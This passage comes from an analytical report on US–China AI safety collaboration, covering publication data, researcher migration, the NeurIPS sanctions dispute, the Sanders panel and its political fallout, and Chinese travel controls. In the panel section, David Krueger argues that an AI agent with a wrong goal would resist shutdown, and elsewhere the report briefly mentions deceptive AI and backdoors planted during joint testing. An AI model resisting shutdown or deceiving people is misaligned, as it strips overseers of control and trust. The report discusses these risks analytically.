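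ASPI also found a decline that growth in purely Chinese papers can't explain, because it covers only China's international collaborations. American scientists took part in nearly half of these in 2016, but in only slightly more than a quarter by the time of ASPI's analysis. Suspicion may have contributed, but so may China's efforts to find partners in countries such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

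### Joint papers in AI safety

The safety figures that Bucknall and colleagues use also come from ETO, which defines the subject very broadly. *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that ETO trained a machine-learning model to find articles on AI safety, security and related topics in a large academic database. The model sometimes picks the wrong articles. Even when it works as intended, it could include both a paper on fooling a face-recognition system and one on AI that deceives its users. The collection leaves out unpublished company research and papers published only in Chinese.

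ETO found about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The yearly number more than quadrupled, but safety still made up only about 2 percent of AI research. Authors at American organisations contributed to 30 percent of the safety articles, and authors at Chinese organisations to 12 percent. Among the most-cited 10 percent of safety articles, the American share was 44 percent and the Chinese share was 18 percent.

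Since most American safety papers have no foreign co-author, the share with a Chinese one must be well below half. Bucknall and colleagues' figures for individual countries can't be added up to get the exact total with foreign co-authors, because a paper with both British and Chinese co-authors counts once for each country.

There appears to be no newer count of joint US–Chinese safety papers. The closest is Stanford's 2026 count of conference papers on "responsible AI", a wider category that includes bias and governance, but it doesn't show how many papers the two countries wrote together. China had 812 such papers in 2025 and the United States 394, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. A year earlier, the United States had led by 788 to 322. American researchers are unlikely to have halved their work on the subject in one year, so part of the swing probably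 comes from how Stanford selected or classified the papers.

### Where AI researchers go

Most of the leading Chinese AI researchers who were in the United States before the pandemic are still there. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 people who had earned their first degree in China, worked or studied at American institutions in 2019, and had a paper at that year's NeurIPS, a top AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

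About 90 percent of Chinese researchers who came to the US for doctorates have historically stayed long term. With a sample of 100, the true figure for this group could be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent, so the study gives no sign of an exodus but could miss a modest increase in departures. It also leaves out anyone who decided not to come.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, is a better guide to that. It traced 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025. The share of top researchers working in China rose from 27.1 percent in 2022 to 40.6 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 46.4 to 34.2 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), adds that 69 percent of the researchers with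 first degrees from China now work there, up from 57 percent.

By a rough estimate, suspicion could explain at most about half of the increase in China's share of top researchers, even if it explained every additional person who stayed. If nearly everyone working in China also studied there, China's share is the proportion of all top researchers who studied in China multiplied by the proportion of that group who work there. That gives about 48% × 57% = 27% for 2022 and 59% × 69% = 41% for 2025. Had the proportion who work in China stayed at 57%, China's share would still have reached about 34%, so roughly half of the increase came from China educating more of the world's top researchers.

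According to The Straits Times' version of an October 2026 New York Times article, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) explains that this figure comes from the same Carnegie study, which compared where authors had studied with where they worked. The ratio therefore reflects many years of moves, not just those made in 2025.

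The imbalance is also partly due to the size of the two groups. Nearly 60 percent of the authors took their first degree in China and only 13 percent in the United States, so if both groups moved at the same rate, about 4.5 researchers would move from China to the United States for every one who moved the other way. The actual ratio is far higher.

Ma also found that the Chinese-origin share of researchers in the United States had risen since 2022. This is compatible with more Chinese researchers staying in China, because the country now produces many more of them.

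Visa rules probably contribute to the trend, but none of these studies measures how much. Sheehan and Zhuang describe long visa renewal delays that began in 2018 and left students unsure whether they could finish their degrees. The Trump administration has since made it harder for companies to hire foreign researchers, while China has introduced a visa for scientists. The effects of these changes may not show yet, because many of the 2025 authors chose where to study or work years earlier.

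Ma has called for an end to the 2020 order that restricts Chinese graduate students. The order is hard to separate from political suspicion because it judges students partly by the university they attended. Ma also thinks China itself attracts researchers, since companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have built what he calls a "formidable" industry there, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026).

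### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, NeurIPS briefly adopted a rule that would have shut out many Chinese researchers. Its handbook for authors, published on 23 March, said that US law required the conference to reject papers from sanctioned institutions. The handbook linked to a government search tool that covered many more organisations than the law required NeurIPS to exclude. Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC were among the companies affected, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers*.

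Caixin Global (2026) reported that the China Computer Federation, a professional body, urged researchers to disengage from the conference unless it changed the rule, and that some senior researchers resigned. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, announced a boycott. The association would stop paying for Chinese scholars to attend and stop counting NeurIPS papers when it evaluated researchers, according to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026).

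NeurIPS reversed course that week. The organisers apologised on the conference website (*The Fortieth Annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems*, 2026) and blamed a miscommunication between the conference's foundation and its lawyers. The Transmitter reported that they replaced the link with one to a narrower list of sanctioned people and companies. The conference now welcomes papers from "all compliant institutions and individuals", so some exclusions remain. The organisers say the policy matches those of ACM and IEEE, two professional bodies that run many computing conferences.

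The rule would have excluded an American who worked for Huawei and admitted a Chinese professor whose university was not under sanctions, so it was not political suspicion in the strict sense. But it shows how an organisation worried about breaking the law can restrict more people than the law does. The Chinese boycott was also indiscriminate, since it threatened the funding and career credit of scholars whose employers had never been under sanctions.

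### AI compared with the life sciences

AI researchers depend less on the federal grants that gave NIH its power over life scientists. Of the 87 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who stayed in the United States, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. Suspicion should therefore do less damage through grants in AI than in the life sciences, although professors are still vulnerable to losing funding.

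Working for a company can reduce or increase the harm from suspicion. An AI engineer who loses a job because of suspicion can often find another, so the damage is smaller than for a biologist who has lost her funding. A safety researcher at a frontier developer is worse off, because no other employer can give her access to that company's unreleased models. The company can also take her off a project without a hearing or public record. Many people could be at risk. According to 凤凰网, The Economist found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university.

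Open publication makes suspicion less damaging. AI researchers commonly post their papers online before peer review, often with the code, so a scientist in Boston can repeat an experiment from Shanghai without contacting the people who did it. This helps less with failed tests and details of incidents, which safety researchers seldom publish. Openness also makes it easy for an investigator or a rival to search for people with Chinese co-authors.

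Losing a partner usually sets back AI research less than biology. Biologists may need a partner's equipment, samples or patients, while most AI experiments need only data and computing power, which each partner can get separately. The exception is joint testing of a private model, where one side has to let the other into its systems. Suspicion could stop such a project, but so could ordinary security precautions. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing could expose both the model and the testing equipment to tampering.

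Suspicion is more damaging in AI because the research has military uses. A public health researcher can usually explain why her work is of little use to an army, but this is harder for an AI researcher because the methods behind a chatbot can also help find flaws in an enemy's software. Some safety work is especially awkward to defend, since testing whether a model can assist a cyberattack requires knowing how to carry one out.

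The same amount of suspicion would probably do less harm to AI research as a whole than to biology, but it could do more harm to safety research that depends on private models or sensitive knowledge. In such a small field, a few people may also provide most of the contact between the two countries, and an average would not show the loss of one of them.

### A study that could isolate the effect

To separate the effect of fear from the effects of visa rules, export controls and China's growth, economists would need an event that frightened some researchers more than others while those other factors affected them all alike. A well-publicised investigation could be such an event. For example, after FBI agents searched Xiaofeng Wang's homes in March 2025, computer scientists at his university or in his specialty had more reason to worry than other computer scientists.

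The study would follow safety researchers in the United States who had worked with Chinese co-authors before the event, and similar researchers whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. It would divide both groups by how close they were to the case. The table shows invented changes in the number of safety papers each researcher published per year.

| | Chinese co-authors | Other foreign co-authors | Difference |
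|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the case | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.7 |
| Far from the case | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 |

The difference of 0.3 papers among researchers far from the case reflects whatever was happening to everyone with Chinese partners. Subtracting it from 0.7 leaves a loss of 0.4 papers a year as the effect of being close to the investigation. The study should count each researcher's total output as well as joint papers, in case some had only hidden their Chinese ties. People would also have to check by hand which papers were really about safety.

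The subtraction in this method would remove the effect of any fear that spread nationwide. That is a serious weakness, since losses in the life sciences were no larger at universities with publicly known investigations.

The field may also be too small for a similar study to detect losses like those in the life sciences. The study of NIH's investigations included 35,140 scientists with Chinese co-authors, and its margins of error were about 1 percentage point for papers and 2 for citations. Because margins grow with the square root of the reduction in sample size, they would be about 6 and 12 points for a study of 1,000 safety researchers and a proportionally smaller comparison group. Such a study could not distinguish the losses found in the life sciences, 2 percent of papers and 10 percent of citations, from chance.

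An experiment could avoid both problems. A foundation that funds small international safety projects could offer a randomly chosen half of its applicants free legal advice and written approval from their university before they start. It would then count how many joint projects went ahead with partners in China and with partners in a country such as Canada. If the offer greatly increased the number of Chinese projects but hardly changed the number of Canadian ones, fear of investigation would be a likely explanation. Help with the extra paperwork for Chinese projects could have a similar effect, so the foundation could give a third group help with the paperwork alone.

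## How did contact with Chinese AI safety researchers become a loyalty question in Washington?

The earlier investigations of scientists usually began with a hidden salary, an omission on a grant form or a copied file. In April 2026, American politicians raised the question of loyalty over a public video discussion at the Capitol. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, had invited two Chinese experts on AI risk to take part. Six weeks later, another senator cited the event when he asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence on American AI policy.

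Sanders was already facing criticism over China. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed broader regulation. According to Fox News, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called the idea "idiocy" and warned that it would give China an edge. Many people who attacked the panel were also attacking the bill.

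### The panel

The discussion was broadcast live on the evening of 29 April and lasted about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). The Chinese speakers joined online from Beijing, where it was the morning of 30 April. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a full transcript.

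The most alarming arguments came from the two scientists who work in North America. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, put the chance that unregulated AI would end civilisation well above 20 percent. David Krueger of the University of Montreal put the risk above 50 percent if nobody acted. Both figures are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases. Krueger argued that companies are building AI agents to work for long periods without supervision, while researchers can neither reliably give an agent the right goals nor tell whether it has acquired the wrong ones. An agent with a wrong goal would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off.

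Tegmark thought this danger gave rival governments a reason to cooperate even without trust. Reagan and Gorbachev did not deeply trust each other either, he said, but each knew that the other did not want a nuclear war. Similarly, neither Washington nor Beijing wants to lose power to a machine.

Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, agreed that nobody has shown how to control superintelligence, in the older sense of AI that far exceeds human abilities. He, Xue and Tegmark had backed a statement calling for a stop to its development. Zeng also doubted that anyone could prove an AI system completely safe, and he opposed letting AI make any decision about nuclear weapons. But he was more hopeful than Krueger about the long run and thought a superintelligence might be altruistic.

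Xue Lan, a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University, said that international efforts on AI risk were fragmented because of uncertainty about the risks, slow regulation and rivalry between the main AI powers. He called the US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" where scientists from both countries could develop safety standards and technology. In the version of his answers that Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance published in *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), he also proposed joint emergency protocols.

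Neither Chinese speaker mentioned data centres or American export controls. Zeng came closest to technical detail, describing a set of tests covering 94 classes of AI threat. A livestreamed conversation involves almost none of the dangers that Bucknall and colleagues associate with joint research, such as leaked secrets and planted backdoors.

Both men hold official posts. Xue chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, which the Ministry of Science and Technology supports, and Zeng is a member. When Sanders introduced the two men, he read out these posts, Xue's fellowship at the Brookings Institution and Zeng's place on a United Nations advisory board. He did not mention that Xue is also a Counsellor of the State Council, an appointed adviser to China's cabinet.

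### What the critics objected to

Before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He argued that safety would suffer if any other country set the global standard, as Responsible Statecraft reported in *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. He compared the panel to asking Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's late socialist president, for economic advice, according to Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*. Bessent was mainly worried about which government writes the rules, a concern that doesn't require doubting anyone's loyalty. But his objection to foreign nationals, taken literally, would also rule out advice from a British or Japanese scientist.

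Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, attacked Sanders in an interview with Fox Business. He called the senator a communist who "embraces Chinese communism", brought up an old visit to the Soviet Union and concluded that Sanders was "a threat to national security", as quoted by Crooks and Liars (2026). Crawford treated Sanders's travels and sympathies as proof of his allegiance, which is a very plain form of political suspicion. A clip of the interview was circulating on the morning of the 29th, so Crawford cannot have been responding to anything the scientists said that evening. Particle News' *House Intel Chair Calls Sanders a National Security Threat Over AI Panel* notes that there was no public finding of an intelligence breach.

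Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, made a more careful objection, telling Fox News that Sanders's concerns about AI were overstated but deserved respect. He said Americans should be asking about child safety and lost jobs, but should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in doing so. Senator Dave McCormick called the panel "crazy" because of China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft, according to Fox's *McCormick Calls Sanders AI Cooperation With China Crazy*. That record is a good reason to keep some visitors out of a laboratory, but the panel was a public livestream and gave the Chinese speakers no access to confidential research.

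Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, Semafor reported in *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). In his office's 11 May *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, he urged the two presidents to let top scientists share technical information and agree on "redlines" for dangerous AI behaviour.

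His comparison with Trump answers Crawford well, because it shows that meeting Chinese representatives is not in itself disloyal, but it is a weaker answer to Sobolik. A president negotiates with intelligence briefings and a staff of China specialists, and he can trade one concession for another. A senator with a panel has none of these advantages and may give up a bargaining position without getting anything in return. Still, the administration did not object to the subject for long. By 14 May, Bessent was telling CNBC about US–China discussions on AI guardrails, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

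### The Bitcoin Policy Institute report

Four days after Bessent's interview, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, published *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), which describes the panel as the culmination of a foreign campaign to slow the building of American data centres. Its author, Sam Lyman, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter and a senior adviser at the Treasury. Before that he worked for Riot Platforms, a digital assets and AI infrastructure company. He was hardly a neutral judge of a panel that his former boss had denounced, though his background doesn't make his evidence wrong.

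Lyman first cites Chinese state media. Outlets such as CGTN and China Daily have blamed American data centres for rising electricity bills, while the Chinese government subsidises up to half of its own data centres' energy costs. This is a double standard, but the outlets published under their own names, and American newspapers were reporting some of the same things.

Lyman then turns to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing organisations. The New York Times reported in 2023 that groups in Singham's network coordinated their output and closely followed Chinese government positions. He cites an estimate that Singham put about $278 million into six American nonprofits between 2017 and 2023. One group in the network, Tricontinental, has argued against American chip controls since 2021. The anti-war group CodePink, which Singham's wife co-founded,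 has campaigned against data centres.

The largest sums in the report come from Europe. Lyman writes that foundations tied to foreign donors, chiefly the Swiss billionaire Hansjörg Wyss and the British billionaire Alan Parker, have given more than $2 billion to American advocacy groups. He says a "significant portion" now reaches the organisations leading the campaign against data centres. The only total he gives for such organisations is $39 million, which went to 12 groups. That is about 2 percent of $2 billion, but the two figures come from different studies and may cover different donors or years.

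Lyman also emphasises the timing, which he sees as a sign of coordination. More than 230 organisations signed a letter demanding a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, and Sanders's bill followed 107 days later. But one would expect roughly the same timing if a senator who already disliked data centres saw that 230 organisations would support a bill against them.

The report is least reliable about the panel itself. Lyman writes that Xue criticised American chip controls on CGTN less than three months before appearing with Sanders, but by the report's own dates the gap was 14 months. He also writes that Xue repeated this criticism on the panel, but the transcript shows that Xue did not. Lyman names Xue and Zeng, describing them as veteran voices of Chinese state media, but does not name Tegmark or Krueger.

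### From a think tank to the tax authorities

Within weeks, three House Republicans cited the report in a June letter alleging a coordinated foreign effort to slow American AI, according to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy Op*. E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition* reports that when a reporter asked President Trump whether Chinese funding of opposition to data centers worried him, he answered, "No, I'm not worried about it."

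Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, was more worried. On 10 June he asked Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, for a full investigation and sent a copy of the letter to the director of the CIA. The letter, released by Senator Cotton's office (2026), has two footnotes, which cite Lyman's report and the 2023 New York Times investigation. Cotton wrote that two of Sanders's four panellists were "Chinese government affiliates" and that one came from Tsinghua, which hosts defence laboratories. He did not name any scientists, but anyone who had heard of the panel could identify Xue.

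One claim grew stronger as people repeated it. In a case against an Indian news site, Delhi police had accused the Chinese government of being the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. Lyman first attributes this accusation correctly to a police chargesheet, but in his conclusion he treats it as a judicial finding. Cotton then attributed the claim to what "various investigations have found."

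Cotton complained that nobody in the network had faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, or FARA. This law requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do political work in the United States at the request or direction of a foreign government or certain other foreign interests. A prosecutor would have to show that somebody abroad requested or directed the work, not just that the people doing it agreed with a foreign government.

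On 21 July Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other members of the House sent Blanche a similar request (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026). They cited Lyman's report, a sequel to it, and news reports that a grand jury was investigating Singham's funding of left-wing groups. They did not mention the panel or name any safety researcher, but they asked whether any organisation engaged in "public advocacy related to AI infrastructure or export controls" should register under FARA. Read literally, that would include an American AI safety charity that lobbies for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a cause Beijing would be very unlikely to fund.

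On 23 September Fox News reported that Jason Smith, who chairs the House Ways and Means Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, had accused the party of using tax-exempt organisations and social media against American data centres (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). They asked Bessent and the Internal Revenue Service to investigate, according to Ben Smith (2026), in *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push*. Bessent's former speechwriter had done much to spread this suspicion.

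The reported targets were nonprofits, and both lawmakers had earlier work to build on. The House Ways and Means Committee had already held a hearing in February on Singham's network and Swiss political money, according to its *Six Key Moments Hearing on Foreign Influence in American Non Profits* (2026). The dispute over data centres added a new subject to that inquiry.

A tax investigation can seriously harm a charity without a trial, because a charity that loses its exemption may also lose its donors. For that reason, federal law makes it a crime for senior executive officials to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer, even indirectly. On 2 September, three weeks before the request became public, senators reminded Bessent of this law in a letter released by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). They were responding to a press report that Treasury officials planned to act against left-leaning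 nonprofits before the midterm elections. The law does not stop members of Congress from asking for an investigation, but it limits how Bessent could respond.

### Covert posts, foreign money and open contact

By the summer, commentators were combining claims that need separate evidence. Rosen (2026) wrote in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate* that the discovery of covert Chinese posts about data centres made Sanders's efforts "appear even more reprehensible". Nobody has shown any connection between the posts and the panel.

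OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published on the day of Cotton's letter, provides good evidence that China uses covert accounts to influence the American debate on AI. OpenAI had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote their instructions in simplified Chinese and hid their locations. Users in one cluster posed as Americans and produced comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. Users in the other cluster attacked American tariffs and technology policy. One of them described the accounts he ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for groups that flood social media with comments.

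OpenAI could read the operators' instructions and some of their work reports, which are much stronger evidence than a resemblance between slogans. It also has an interest in the outcome, because it depends on new data centres and was a target of a related network. But its own findings on impact weaken its warning, since most of the posts got little or no response and OpenAI put the operation in the lowest category of its scale for measuring reach. It named no American organisation or safety researcher as a participant.

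The claim that foreigners fund critics of data centres is partly true. Some of the groups take money from European foundations, and CodePink has received a lot from Singham, an American citizen who lives in China. Their funding does not show that the donors created the opposition. In Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, support for building new ones fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent in April 2026, according to a Washington Post poll that Lyman cites. Campaigners with foreign money may have contributed to the fall, but so may electricity bills and noise. Even Cotton accepts in his letter that Americans have valid concerns about energy costs.

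Nor has the money been traced to AI safety research. The New York Post columnist Lydia Moynihan attacked the funders of "AI doomerism" in a column excerpted on bubbles.town. Her main target was Coefficient Giving, the organisation of the former Facebook executive Dustin Moskovitz. He is an American donor, and she complained about how much he was spending.

The evidence that open scientific contact serves the Chinese government is much thinner. It would have to show that Beijing arranged the contact, dictated what the scientists said or gained something it could not have got by reading their papers. Sanders issued the invitations, and Lyman offers no evidence that anyone in Beijing prompted him to. Lyman instead points to what he calls "convergence", meaning that Chinese state media, Singham's groups and the panel all seemed to favour slowing American AI. But people can want the same policy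 for unrelated reasons. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who is fiercely hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, also wants strict limits on AI, and Tegmark appeared on his podcast on the day of the panel.

Beijing may still have gained some prestige. Xue told a Capitol audience that China regulates AI "in a balanced way", and Sanders did not ask him about censorship. The Townhall opinion column *Herr Platner Is Taking Democrat Credibility Down With Him* (2026) reports complaints that the panel legitimised China's approach to AI. This is a fair criticism of how Sanders ran the discussion, and he could have addressed it by asking Xue about censorship.

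### Can Chinese experts with state posts speak freely?

The best argument against such panels is that the speakers' jobs limit what they can say in public. Xue advises the cabinet and chairs a committee under a ministry. In China Daily in 2022, Zeng opposed "exclusive groups" in AI governance and used one of Xi Jinping's foreign policy slogans. Either man could lose his position if he publicly contradicted the government on a sensitive subject. American listeners therefore cannot tell whether they are hearing a scientist's opinion or the government's, and the speaker may be unable to tell them. The argument applies even if both men are honest, and even if they privately disagree with every official policy.

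The problem is worst when a speaker describes China. In an invented example, a professor in Xue's position would praise Chinese regulation 95 times out of 100 if it worked well and 90 times out of 100 if it worked badly. A listener who thought it equally likely to work well or badly should, after hearing the praise, raise the probability that it works well only from 50 to about 51 percent.

Scientific claims are different because other people can test them. Zeng appealed to Gödel's work on the limits of mathematical proof to argue that provably safe AI may be impossible. Many logicians would say he applied the theorem too broadly, and they can judge that without knowing who employs him. Tegmark and Krueger also made his main point, that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so a listener who ignored both Chinese speakers would still have heard it.

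People who favour contact reply that these men's official posts are the reason to talk to them. An independent critic in Beijing might speak more frankly, but he would have less chance of changing policy. Fox News quotes a researcher, apparently Zeng, as having told TIME that he was "highly involved in policymaking" through national committees. It also reports that Xue helped to set up a national AI safety body. Fox presented these ties as grounds for concern, but an American who wanted to get a warning to the Chinese leadership would look for the same ties. The Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences could not stray far from official positions either, yet Khrushchev took up a proposal they had helped to write.

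This reply applies better to private meetings than to the panel. In private, a Chinese adviser can ask questions, admit a problem or try out an idea that he would not want quoted. On a livestream he is also speaking to his superiors. Sanders chose the format that most limited what his guests could say, but it was also the only one that let the American public judge them.

Leading Chinese universities are public and many senior Chinese AI experts advise the government, so a ban on listening to anyone with a state post would leave very few people to talk to. It would be more practical to disclose each speaker's official roles at the start, as Sanders partly did, and to give little weight to what speakers say about their own government.

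### Have researchers withdrawn from contact?

No American safety researcher is named in Lyman's first report, OpenAI's report or the letters from Cotton and Gooden, but commentators were less restrained. A Washington Examiner headline read *America’s AI doomers are doing Beijing’s work*, a charge that applies to anyone who warns of catastrophe from AI. Nathan Leamer, who runs the advocacy group Build American AI, wrote that Sanders had let "2 members of CCP-controlled organizations" join his "anti innovation party". Leamer's group gets its money from a political fund to which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given $25 million.

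The journalist Robert Wright reported Leamer's remarks in NonZero's *AI and the New McCarthyism*. He argues that parts of the AI industry portray their critics as unpatriotic because this discourages both domestic regulation and international agreements. Wright fears that people of Chinese ancestry in American technology companies will be afraid to take part in the debate. He concedes that Leamer has not tried to get anyone fired, and he does not expect anything like the Hollywood blacklists. He is warning about what might happen, and gives no example of a researcher who has pulled out of a meeting or joint project.

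There seems to be no such example on the public record, and no one has surveyed researchers about it. The panellists are poor evidence either way, because people who agree to appear on a livestream with a senator are probably less easily frightened than most. The researchers with the most to fear would be those on temporary visas, those with family in China and those whose employers depend on tax-exempt status or federal money. If one of them declined an invitation to Beijing in May 2026 out of fear, she may have told the organiser only that she was busy.

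The organisers of unofficial dialogues could look for a chilling effect, because they know whom they invited before and after April 2026, who accepted, and who asked to be left off the published list of participants. If Americans began refusing more often and Europeans invited to the same meetings did not, that would be the first direct sign of a chilling effect in this field. More requests for anonymity would suggest that people were still willing to meet but had become afraid to be seen doing so.

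## How does the Chinese government restrict its own AI researchers?

The Chinese government can stop researchers from attending meetings abroad. It controls its AI experts mostly by requiring them to get permission before they travel or send technology out of the country. Some of these controls are in published law, but the ones that reportedly affect leading AI staff most are informal, and nearly everything known about them comes from one news organisation.

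### The exit rules of 2026

On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued Order 841, a regulation on exit and entry that took effect on 15 September. The full text, in Xinhua's *受权发布丨国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), gives three grounds for barring a Chinese citizen from leaving the country.

| Ground | Who decides | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Police detention for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
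| Illegal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province after an embassy or similar body has checked the facts | 6 months to 3 years after the person returns |
| Breaking export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments | No term stated |

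The third ground matters most to AI researchers. It applies only if a person has broken a rule and the breach may endanger security, as Song and Guan (2026) point out in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary from the Chinese law firm Han Kun. They conclude that officials are not allowed to ban people from leaving solely because of their job or employer.

The second condition is easy to meet, however, because it requires only that a breach "may" endanger security. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore said that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). He added that outsiders would learn only from actual cases how China uses the rules. There seems to be no public case yet of a ban on the third ground.

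The agency that imposes a ban must normally give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to seek redress. But if notice could affect national security or a criminal investigation, "the person need not be notified", in Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). A technology case could easily fall under this exception, since the ban itself rests on security grounds. The researcher might then discover the ban at passport control, where officers tell her only what the agency included in its notice to them. Under Chinese administrative law, people usually seek redress by asking a government body to reconsider or by suing in court, which is hard for somebody who doesn't know what she is supposed to have done.

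Officials also have an older and broader power. Under the exit and entry law in force since 2013, State Council departments can stop any citizen from leaving the country if they decide that the departure may endanger national security or interests. The citizen need not have committed a violation, so the two conditions that Song and Guan describe limit only the newer power.

Order 841 also affects invitations. A Chinese institute that invites an American to a workshop is responsible for the truth of its invitation letter and can be fined up to 50,000 yuan if the letter is false. A foreigner who makes false statements in a visa application can be banned from entering China for one to five years. An American who attends a technical meeting on a tourist visa would therefore risk being banned.

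### Travel approvals at private companies

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) cited anonymous people "familiar with the matter" who said that those doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reported that companies were also asking leading researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek earlier in the year.

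Bloomberg reported on 28 September that the controls now also covered the spouses and children of certain executives at AI and chip companies, who needed approval for even a short trip. 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese site Newtalk, says that this was not a blanket ban and that it was unclear whether it applied to the families of all the restricted staff. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same report, adds that two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had told several specialists about the rule.

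All of these articles rely on Bloomberg, so they do not confirm one another. The claim is plausible, since Bloomberg had several sources and The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, had reported in early 2025 that officials were telling AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States. But no written order, list of names or count of refusals is public. Without knowing how often officials refuse requests, outsiders cannot tell whether the rule is mainly a nuisance or amounts to an exit ban.

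The legal basis is unclear too. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) treats Order 841 as the foundation for the wider controls, but an engineer's husband does not break any export rule by taking a week's holiday in Thailand. The approvals may rest on the older power or on arrangements with employers. Song and Guan stress the difference between an employer's internal approval and an exit ban, which immigration officers enforce at the border. An engineer who travels without her employer's approval may lose her job, but she can still leave the country if she has her passport.

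According to 吳, officials want to keep technology from leaving the country through key staff and their relatives, while outsiders suspect the aim is to stop whole families from emigrating. An engineer whose children are in Hangzhou has a strong reason to come home.

Requiring an engineer to get approval because of what she knows is not political suspicion, since a colleague in the same job with no foreign friends would need it too. Restricting her husband is closer to political suspicion, because the government is judging him by his marriage rather than by anything he knows or has done.

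### The Manus case

The American company Meta bought Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots that moved to Singapore, for about $2 billion. In March 2026 the Chinese authorities reportedly barred Manus's chief executive from leaving China, according to *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC. In April Beijing ordered the companies to cancel the deal, and Meta has since begun separating their operations and data systems.

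According to InternetUA's account of the Bloomberg report, Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus. 黃 writes that there is no evidence that the case directly caused the travel controls. Both can be true. The first controls and the dispute over the sale both date from early 2026, so the timing doesn't show whether one led to the other.

The case shows that Beijing was willing to stop an AI executive from travelling months before Order 841 existed. CISTEC thinks the regulation now gives such bans a clearer legal basis. Manus was legally a Singaporean company, so its founders' presence in China gave Beijing leverage it might not have had over the company alone.

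Since 1 July 2026, China's technology export rules have also explicitly covered technology that a company transfers by sending technical staff abroad or arranging cross-border training, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *中国对外投资规则迎来新变化* (2026).

### Beijing's reasons

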